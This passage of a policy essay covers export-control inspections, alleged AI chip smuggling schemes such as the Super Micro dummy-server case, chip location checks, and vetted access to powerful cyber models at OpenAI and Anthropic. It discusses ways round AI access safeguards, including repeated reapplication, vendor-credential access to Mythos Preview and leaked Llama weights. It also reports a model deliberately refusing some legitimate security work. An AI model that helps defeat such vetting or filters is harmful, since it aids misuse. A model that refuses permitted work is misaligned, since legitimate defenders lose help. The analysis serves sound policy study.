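The auditors' other findings don't depend on the denominator. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the case system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. The goods in those 23 cases were worth only about $1.75 million, although price is a poor guide to military value. Officers had visited the buyers in most of the remaining 76 cases, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. The guidance allows ten days for a favourable result and five for an unfavourable one, yet half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

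Because the files stayed open, specialists failed to open an investigation in five cases and failed to add Chinese companies to the watch list in 13. The bureau's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor has to open each record to find the late ones. After the audit, the bureau opened investigations or added the companies to the watch list in the 13 cases. It also marked the buyers it had never visited as needing extra scrutiny.

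The auditors concluded that the bureau had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls. The bureau disputed this, arguing that inspections are only one part of enforcement. Its objection to the wording is fair, since it also investigates companies, seizes shipments and imposes fines. The auditors replied that inspection is still the bureau's main way of verifying that buyers have not diverted goods. The bureau also blamed weaknesses left by the previous administration, but the inspector general had already reported in March 2020, before that administration took office, that some checks had stayed open for years without a final rating.

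### Officers, travelling agents and trade promoters

How much a visit reveals depends partly on who makes it. GAO found in its firearms report that export control officers carried out about 55% of the bureau's firearms checks from fiscal 2021 to 2023. Special agents who flew in from the United States did another 38%, and diplomats did the rest. As of October 2024, 26 of the 36 countries that the government considered high-risk for gun diversion or misuse had no assigned export control officer.

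The travelling agents know how to investigate but usually don't know the country. Their trips last about two weeks and generally take place between May and September, after Congress has approved the year's budget. The trips are therefore poorly suited to pre-licence checks, which the bureau is supposed to complete within 14 days of a request. Diplomats are already in the country and know the local customs, but they generally have no investigative experience, and the bureau asks them to do checks as a favour.

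Some of the diplomats also had a conflict of interest. Commerce's trade promotion staff carried out 14 of the firearms checks, most of them before the bureau had decided on a licence. In 11 of these, the person conducting or assisting with the check also had to recruit foreign buyers for an American gun trade fair. Twice, an officer registered a company for the fair while completing the check on it. GAO doesn't show that this changed any rating, but a trade promoter has a reason to hope that a customer passes. Commerce agreed that the two roles may conflict.

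On at least two other occasions, local embassy employees carried out checks alone in a high-risk country. The bureau's policy forbids this except in extraordinary circumstances, and its officials did not know it had happened until GAO found out.

In 2023 someone used an American gun, legally exported to Peru under a Commerce licence, to assassinate a presidential candidate in neighbouring Ecuador. The following year Commerce adopted a presumption of denial for sales to non-government buyers in the 36 high-risk countries. The bureau repealed that rule in September 2025, and says in its annual report that the rule gave up markets to foreign manufacturers without improving national security. With fewer licences refused, preventing diversion in those countries depends more on inspections, but the bureau has had few inspectors there.

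### Comparing the results

The American programmes publish enough figures for a rough comparison.

| Programme | Fiscal years | Checks | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Russia and Belarus | 2022–2023 | 676 | 80% |
| Commerce, firearms | 2021–2023 | 310 | 92% |
| State, firearms | 2017–2019 | 376 | 73% |
| State, Blue Lantern | 2022 | 226 | 70% |
| State, Blue Lantern | 2025 | more than 350 | 73% |

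In 2020, responsibility for most non-military guns moved from State to Commerce. Commerce's firearms checks equalled 1.6% of the licence applications it decided, compared with 1.2% for State, yet Commerce found far fewer problems. Its inspectors may have missed some, but the two agencies also checked at different stages. State did most of its checks before deciding on a licence, when doubtful buyers had not yet been rejected, whereas Commerce mostly visited buyers it had already approved. State's figures also include fully automatic weapons, which it still controls.

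Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of the Blue Lantern checks closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable. The rate fell to 27% in fiscal 2025, but this may not be progress. It fell from 40% to 10% in sub-Saharan Africa and rose from about 17% to 50% in South and Central Asia. Officials began roughly 27 checks in the first region and 16 in the second in fiscal 2025, so a few cases could produce swings of this size. All these programmes also deliberately choose suspicious targets, so a lower rate may only mean that officials chose different companies.

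State and Commerce could each benefit from the other's bad inspection results. State's watch list has about 295,000 entries. In 2019 the departments signed an agreement to share their lists. The agreement expired in November 2022, and officials noticed about two weeks later. They kept sharing informally, but GAO found that they still had no new agreement in January 2025.

### How much diversion the checks miss or deter

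The two audits show that the bureau inspects few shipments and often fails to act on what it finds, but they don't estimate how much diversion took place. The auditors had also planned to assess how the bureau prosecutes violations involving Russia and Belarus, but gave up because the bureau had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened during the audit period. Cases generally take four or five years, so most of the suspected violations had not been resolved.

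GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign governments might have broken the conditions on American weapons. That count isn't a reliable measure of how often governments break the rules, because it also depends on how hard the department looks for violations.

The audits can't measure deterrence either. The auditors correctly wrote that checking under 1% of exports gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat, but this doesn't show that the checks have no effect. Buyers may overestimate the chance of a visit, as the Uruguayan firms did with tax audits.

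The bureau could learn more from the checks it already makes. Its guidance says it needs better reports on trends, but the case system can't combine data from different sources. The specialists also kept no supporting records of why they chose each shipment, so no one can now work out from the 676 Russia and Belarus checks which warning signs pointed to diverted goods and which turned up honest companies.

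## Diversion after approval: the case of AI chips

AI chips are hard to control by visiting buyers. An advanced chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, fits in hand luggage and works just as well after it is resold. Chinese companies have good reason to seek American chips because China's best AI chips are much less capable, as Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June. In several recent American cases, prosecutors allege that chips passed from a reviewed buyer to an unreviewed one.

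### Where the review loses the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips in these cases, but it often doesn't sell them to the company that will run them. It may sell to a server maker, which builds the chips into machines and sells those to a data-centre company, which rents them out by the hour. Each seller knows its own buyer fairly well but knows hardly anything about the later ones. In the year to January 2025, according to its annual report, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but sent less than 2% of its shipments there. Many firms handle their purchasing through Singapore for ordinary reasons, but a reviewer who knows who paid for a chip may still not know where it is.

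The simplest way to divert a chip is to resell it. A more careful smuggler sets up a front company with an address and a plausible business, so that the seller finds nothing wrong with the buyer. Smugglers can also send the chips through a third country so that the seller's paperwork need not mention China. In 2024 and 2025 an American company could generally sell advanced chips to a non-Chinese customer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand without a licence, so the seller's own checks were the only end-use review before delivery.

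A Chinese company can also use the chips without bringing them to China, by opening a subsidiary abroad or renting computing from a foreign data centre. Since late 2023, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips will be, but renting transfers no chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He complained of methods that "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Better inspections might catch violations, but an inspector has no grounds to object to a rental that the rules allow, so those rentals need a different remedy.

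### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

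Prosecutors describe the alleged scheme in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the company itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, which nobody had a licence to do.

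Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, though it doesn't allege that all of the servers did. If a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 8,300 servers, containing roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips.

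The growth in Company-1's orders was a real warning sign, and Super Micro's compliance staff spotted it. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, describes how they put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

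For the company's audit in August 2025, the defendants and their associates allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, physical copies that didn't work. In December the Commerce Department planned a post-shipment verification of its own. Before the officials came, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them, and put them back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this.

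It is unclear from the government's release whether the dummies fooled the Commerce inspectors or what first led investigators to the scheme, so the case can't be used to judge whether the inspection failed or helped expose the fraud. The inspection took place in December, about seven months after the $510 million in servers had allegedly left for China, so even a perfect inspection would have found them gone.

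An inspector could make this fraud much harder by switching on some of the machines. If a third of the servers in a warehouse were dummies and the inspector tested ten at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy would be about 98%. Testing requires electricity, time and the buyer's consent. Even without a test, a warehouse full of boxed servers is suspicious, because servers lose value quickly and earn nothing until someone plugs them in.

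Super Micro's compliance staff had a harder job because Liaw, one of the people allegedly working against them, had co-founded the company and sat on its board. He was also responsible for bringing in business, so any hold on a large customer counted against his results. The chief executive said the company had itself been deceived, and its independent directors started an investigation that covers the wider compliance programme. A seller's review can work only if those responsible for sales cannot overrule it, and it isn't yet clear how far that was true at Super Micro.

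Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea establishes his own guilt and makes the government's general account more credible, but it proves nothing against Liaw or Chang. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

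FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called the indictment a major success for law enforcement in disrupting smuggling networks. The indictment may well have stopped further shipments and frightened other brokers, but it came too late to prevent the diversion of the servers already in China.

### Smaller cases

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a much smaller operation, over which prosecutors charged four people living in the United States in November 2025. The group allegedly used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, as a front. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. One defendant allegedly supplied chips through his own electronics business in Alabama, and the group allegedly sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

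Prosecutors say that two shipments got through with 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and that law enforcement stopped two more containing newer chips. An ordinary check of the buyer might have raised doubts, because an estate agency has no obvious use for hundreds of AI processors, but a supplier involved in the plan won't question the order.

Other defendants allegedly used much the same methods. In a Texas case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty over at least $160 million worth of chips they exported or tried to export. They had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In March 2026 the department announced charges over an alleged attempt to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S.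 Citizens Charged*). In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

| Case | Goods | Review before the chips moved on | Legal stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion in servers sold to the intermediary | Seller's approvals, holds and audits | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive when charged |
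| Florida front company | 400 chips exported, two more shipments stopped | A supplier who was allegedly part of the scheme | Charged November 2025 |
| Texas | $160 million in chips, exported or attempted | Shipping papers, which the exporters falsified | Guilty pleas |
| Thailand route | Millions of dollars' worth of chips sought | The hardware company's own checks, if any | Charged March 2026 |
| California company owner | More than $300 million in servers | Not public | Arrested October 2026 |

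Investigators found all of these schemes, so we can't tell from them how well undetected schemes work. The clearest case of prevention among them is the stopped shipments in Florida. Criminal investigators who were already watching the group were responsible for that, and their success did not depend on a government review of the buyer.

### Megaspeed: suspicion without a result

The Super Micro defendants allegedly hid the chips from a seller's compliance staff. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. The government and Nvidia both had suspicions early on, but more than two years later nobody has publicly established where all the chips are.

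The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

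This inspection was stronger than the usual end-use check, since local law enforcement took part and the agents already had a reason to be there. The two departments haven't published the findings. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of 1 December 2026, it faced no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

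Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who isn't known to be related to Alice Huang, told senators on 3 December that he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024. He said Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). If he is right about the year, he learned of the investigation at least five months before the "no sell" listing.

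A supplier has reasons not to drop a customer at the first sign of trouble. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, and a sudden refusal to sell could warn a suspect that the government is watching. But if a customer is reluctant to show the supplier its chips, the supplier can pause sales without proving a crime, or make access to the chips a condition of the next order.

It is also unclear when sales to Megaspeed stopped. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter told congressional investigators that he directed Nvidia to block them in October 2025, four months after the date that Jensen Huang and the government give. He added that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about its block on entities in Alice Huang's network. The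 June listing and the October order may have been separate steps, and the committee's Republicans chose which parts of the interview to publish. But a "no sell" list that distributors haven't seen stops only direct sales, and a blocked customer could still order the same chips from a server maker.

Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. In a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, a few dozen could go missing through bad record-keeping or repairs. But in the Florida case, one of the shipments that agents stopped contained 50 chips. A company that accepts gaps of this size needs another way to notice when small losses at many sites add up.

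Another weakness in Nvidia's review of Megaspeed was Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang. In 2025 the two met with other Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singaporean investigation into her. Teter later asked Commerce's enforcement officials about the American investigation, and they said it would be "highly unusual" to share such information. When the committee asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this inquiry made as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". This motive is only suspected, and nobody has shown that it changed a sale. Still, it would have been better for somebody with no personal stake to make the decision about Megaspeed.

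### Can chips leak while the seller complies?

For years Nvidia, the company best placed to know, maintained that no one was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted any, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*. Two days later, NPR reports, he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. This concession contradicts the company's earlier denials but not his statement about Megaspeed, because he didn't say that Megaspeed was responsible.

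Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the company can't control how its chips move through a supply chain he called "very complicated" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

This can be true because much of a seller's legal responsibility for what later buyers do depends on what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang that she couldn't tell whether she was seeing "willful blindness" or incompetence. The difference is important for Nvidia because incompetence may not be an offence.

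Nvidia's responsibility could therefore depend on what the government told it, and when. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that Commerce sent to the company. If officials had warned Nvidia about particular customers, its claim of ignorance would be much weaker. The government would bear some of the blame if officials had suspected customers without telling Nvidia, because it would have expected the company to act on information it didn't have.

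A rule based on knowledge also gives sellers a reason not to look closely at their customers, because what they learn could oblige them to stop selling, and without that knowledge they keep both the sale and a defence. The rule against wilful avoidance is meant to remove this incentive, but it is hard to prove that a company chose not to find something out. A fixed duty, such as locating a random sample of chips every year, would be easier to enforce, because an official could check whether the seller had done it without proving what anyone knew.

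### How many chips?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the best-known estimate. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A range this wide means that nobody outside the smuggling networks has good data, so the median summarizes educated guesses and shouldn't be read as a count.

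The prosecutions suggest that the bottom of that range is low. If the Super Micro allegations are true and my assumed server prices are roughly right, a single intermediary bought four to seven times as many chips over two years as the lowest estimate for all of China in one year.

Investigators have also presumably missed some schemes. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, the government has charged 17 people in six investigations since January 2025, over chips worth billions of dollars. These totals depend on both how much smuggling there is and how many agents investigate it.

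Legal sales were probably much larger than smuggled ones. Nvidia reported $17.1 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the year to January 2025, which nearly matches calendar 2024. At an assumed $30,000 each, 140,000 smuggled chips would be worth $4.2 billion, or about a quarter of Nvidia's China revenue. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure includes products other than AI chips. It also understates the importance of smuggling, because the AI chips Nvidia could legally sell to China were deliberately weaker than the ones smugglers wanted.

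### Changing who needs a licence

The US government has tried to bring more of these buyers under review. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which the headquarters rule already covered. Such a rule works when ownership is visible, as with the overseas branch of a large Chinese cloud company. It does little about a front company whose owners are hidden, or a Malaysian company that rents its own chips to a customer in Beijing.

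Another approach is to require a licence for sales to the transit countries. Officials would then review the buyer before delivery, and a false statement on the application would be an offence in its own right. But officials would see much the same documents as the seller does now. Company-1 allegedly had false leases ready for Super Micro's staff, and could have sent the same leases to a licensing officer. The requirement would also delay purchases by every honest data centre in those countries, and add to the workload of an agency that already visits very few buyers before it decides on a licence.

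Washington loosened its policy on the H200, and some future buyers helped shape the conditions. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, sent him proposed national security conditions around early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with American officials.

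Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and a condition that no buyer can meet would amount to a ban. Normally, though, other people can read the proposals and object. Here the seller wanted the sales, and it spoke for the buyers whose conduct the conditions were meant to limit.

Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as go-betweens for H200 sales. When the committee raised reports that the firms might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It does matter, because the government licenses a named buyer for a stated use, and a chip that moves from a shopping website to a military laboratory has escaped that review without leaving China.

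### Asking the chip where it is

Some lawmakers want advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, because inspectors struggle to collect that evidence. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require this, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message travels both ways, so a reply that takes t milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 100 × t kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. Southern China is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay it but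 not make it arrive sooner.

A late answer proves much less, because a busy network can delay a chip that hasn't moved. The test is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is than at showing that it was smuggled. Inspectors could still use it to focus their visits on chips that answer late or not at all. The dummies in the Super Micro case would have failed at once, because a non-working copy has no key to sign with.

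A determined smuggler might extract the key and put it in another device at the approved address, or keep the chip off the internet. How hard it would be to extract the key depends on how well the manufacturer protects it. A chip kept offline would at least stop responding, but someone would then have to follow up, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has been slow to do that even after its own failed inspections.

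Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches" or back doors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This is a strong argument against chips that can be disabled remotely. It is weaker against location checks, which don't require that ability, although any added code that answers outside messages gives attackers another possible way in. Nvidia has since built location software that customers can choose to install. Smugglers would not install it, but if most honest customers did, buyers who refused would stand out.

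Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports its position and buy from another supplier, in which case the United States would learn nothing about where their computing happens. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip contained any back door.

Location checks also can't detect remote use. If a Chinese company in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the checks will still show the chip in Malaysia. Only the data-centre operator can see who is using the chip, and even the operator may not know much about its customers.

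## Restricted access to AI models

A data-centre operator can see which customers are using its chips. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can also see what each customer asked and what the model answered, and it can close an account at once. In two early releases, OpenAI and Meta both vetted the people who wanted their models, but only OpenAI kept its model on its own computers, where it could still monitor use and cut off access.

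### GPT-3 and Llama

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, then its largest language model, to developers who applied and explained what they wanted to build. Developers needed a second approval to launch a product. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI argued that nobody could predict everything people would do with GPT-3, and that it could cut off a harmful user's access, which would be impossible after an open-source release. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for access in November 2021.

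One of the approved products was AI Dungeon, a game that wrote stories with its players. In 2021 OpenAI found through monitoring that some players were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI had approved the game's maker, Latitude, but had never vetted the players. It told Latitude to stop this use, and Latitude could try because every story passed through its servers. Latitude added a filter, but it also blocked innocent phrases, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and players were angry that staff might read their private stories.

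In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a family of language models. Instead of hosting the models, it offered the weights to researchers, who had to apply, be approved case by case and accept a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. Meta said some people had tried to get round its approval process, but defended the policy.

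More careful vetting could hardly have prevented a leak. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people, and each had only a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak would still have been over 99%, and one leak was enough to make the weights permanently available to anyone. A stolen password for a hosted model also gives an outsider access, but the provider can cancel the password. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted a behavioural-use licence.

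### OpenAI's tiers

Today's restricted programmes for cybersecurity all begin with hosted models. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with an automated identity check for individuals and a separate arrangement for a few organisations that needed models with fewer restrictions. In April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief UK. It also added tiers and offered the highest tier GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model with extra training for security work.

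OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access available in May. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The ordinary model refuses and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks which version of the software a company is running. For an approved defender, the same model writes the demonstration but won't use it against a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group after stronger checks, builds a tool for the live website and tries it on a test service.

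Approval loosens the filters but doesn't switch them off. OpenAI said in May that its safeguards would still block approved defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. A misuser wrongly approved at the middle level therefore gets less than the full model.

In the example, the user names the website to attack but offers no evidence that its owner agreed to the test, and an identity check can't supply it. A qualified tester with a clean record can attack a system without permission, and the request may look identical to one from a tester with a signed contract. OpenAI acknowledged this when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Its identity checks mainly address who is using the model.

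### Mythos: from 50 partners to an application form

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, and reported that about 40 more organisations responsible for critical software would get access. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's much smaller group with OpenAI's attempt to reach as many defenders as it could verify.

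The argument for the short list was that Anthropic chose partners for what they protected. A company whose software runs on hundreds of millions of computers has a strong reason to find flaws before others do, and already has a reputation to lose. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the original 50 or so once they met Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

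This kind of selection also gives the licensor a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and noted that selective access lets the companies restrict dangerous abilities while still selling them. An AI company can earn money by approving a customer, which an ethics board or licensing officer normally can't. But it also has a lot to lose from a publicised attack, so it isn't obvious which way these incentives bias its decisions.

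In its June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model. The release is consistent with the announcement if Fable 5 blocks a very broad range of requests. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work along with dangerous requests.

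The US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). The clearance covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). No government could have suspended access to the first Llama weights in this way.

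Fable later returned to general sale. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Similarly, OpenAI described its first preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber as mainly more permissive than GPT‑5.5, and didn't intend it to be much more capable.

An exporter that refuses a buyer keeps the chip, but an applicant refused by an AI company can usually still use a public version of the same model and try to defeat its filters. If those filters are weak, someone planning misuse has little reason to apply. Vetting therefore can't make up for poor safeguards on the public version, though it does let a company keep those safeguards strict without shutting out every honest security team.

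### Applying for Mythos today

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which until then had covered only its less powerful models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The details below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
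|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual who wants Defense access needs a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), the US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier, and existing Glasswing members will move into that tier.

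For the Red Team tier, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does this work professionally. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract document or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic asks for links to registries and issuers that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

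This design is better than the paper reviews that GAO passed using invented companies, because much of the evidence comes from someone other than the applicant. A front company set up last month would fail, but one that an intelligence service or a criminal group had prepared a year ago, with two genuinely certified employees, might pass. A redacted report is also hard to check, because the redactions can hide evidence that it is false.

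The rules differ in how far Anthropic relies on the licensee's word. Applicants for the Red Team tier must attest that they run background checks on staff and use devices the organisation controls, and Anthropic may have no easy way to confirm this. Its software enforces other conditions. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. This is much stronger than a licence clause because nobody has to discover the breach or go to court.

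A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. This is reasonable for an honest firm that sent the wrong document, but it would also let a patient misuser make ten attempts in a few months. The 65% chance of success calculated earlier for ten attempts assumed that a reviewer refuses 90% of misusers and treats each attempt as new. Anthropic can lower that chance by comparing each application with earlier ones. A government ID helps with this because it is harder to replace than an email address. A company that applies through a different subsidiary each time would be harder to recognise.

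### Refusals and removals

OpenAI and Anthropic can both withdraw access at their own discretion, but neither appears to have published how many applicants it has refused or how many approved users it later removed for misuse. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether removals are rare because the vetting works, because users hide their misuse well, or because the companies seldom look for it.

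The companies publish more about the benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher, because its data comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. These results are impressive and a good argument for giving defenders access, but they can't show how often an approved user did something else with the model.

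A removal count would also be an imperfect measure, since a company that monitored its users more closely would report more removals. But the company could also publish the number of approved users, the number of accounts its staff investigated and the reasons for each removal, without naming customers, which would at least allow comparisons between tiers.

### People the review never saw

Vetting failed from the start to limit Mythos Preview to approved users. About two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using it since the day of the announcement. Reportedly, they had gained access through a third-party vendor and had not used the model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

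If the report is right, the harm was probably small. The breach does not show that the review of Glasswing's partners was careless, because nobody in the group had applied. Anthropic could have assessed all 50 partners perfectly and still had the same breach. A review covers the named licensee, but employees, contractors, vendors and anyone who obtains their credentials can also reach the model. Some of them may work for the licensor's own suppliers.

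The group's reported restraint may also have made its members harder to notice. Filters for cyber misuse flag dangerous requests, so they would miss someone who uses a model without authorisation to get help with a website. To detect that person, a company has to monitor who is connecting as well as what they ask, for instance by looking for unfamiliar devices or more users than it approved.

Anthropic's current rules narrow this gap. An organisation in either of the upper tiers may give access only to members of the team named in its application, and if it hires outside testers, the testing firm should submit its own application. But if about 200 Glasswing members each filled 25 places in the Specialized tier, 5,000 people would have the least restricted version, and Anthropic would rely on their employers for much of its information about them.

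The rules also cover the licensee's customers. A security company that wants to use the model for client work must apply again for each service or product. In an approved service, the company's own staff operate the model and give clients only the finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers send their own requests to the model. Such products would recreate the AI Dungeon problem with more dangerous abilities.

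### Resold and stolen accounts

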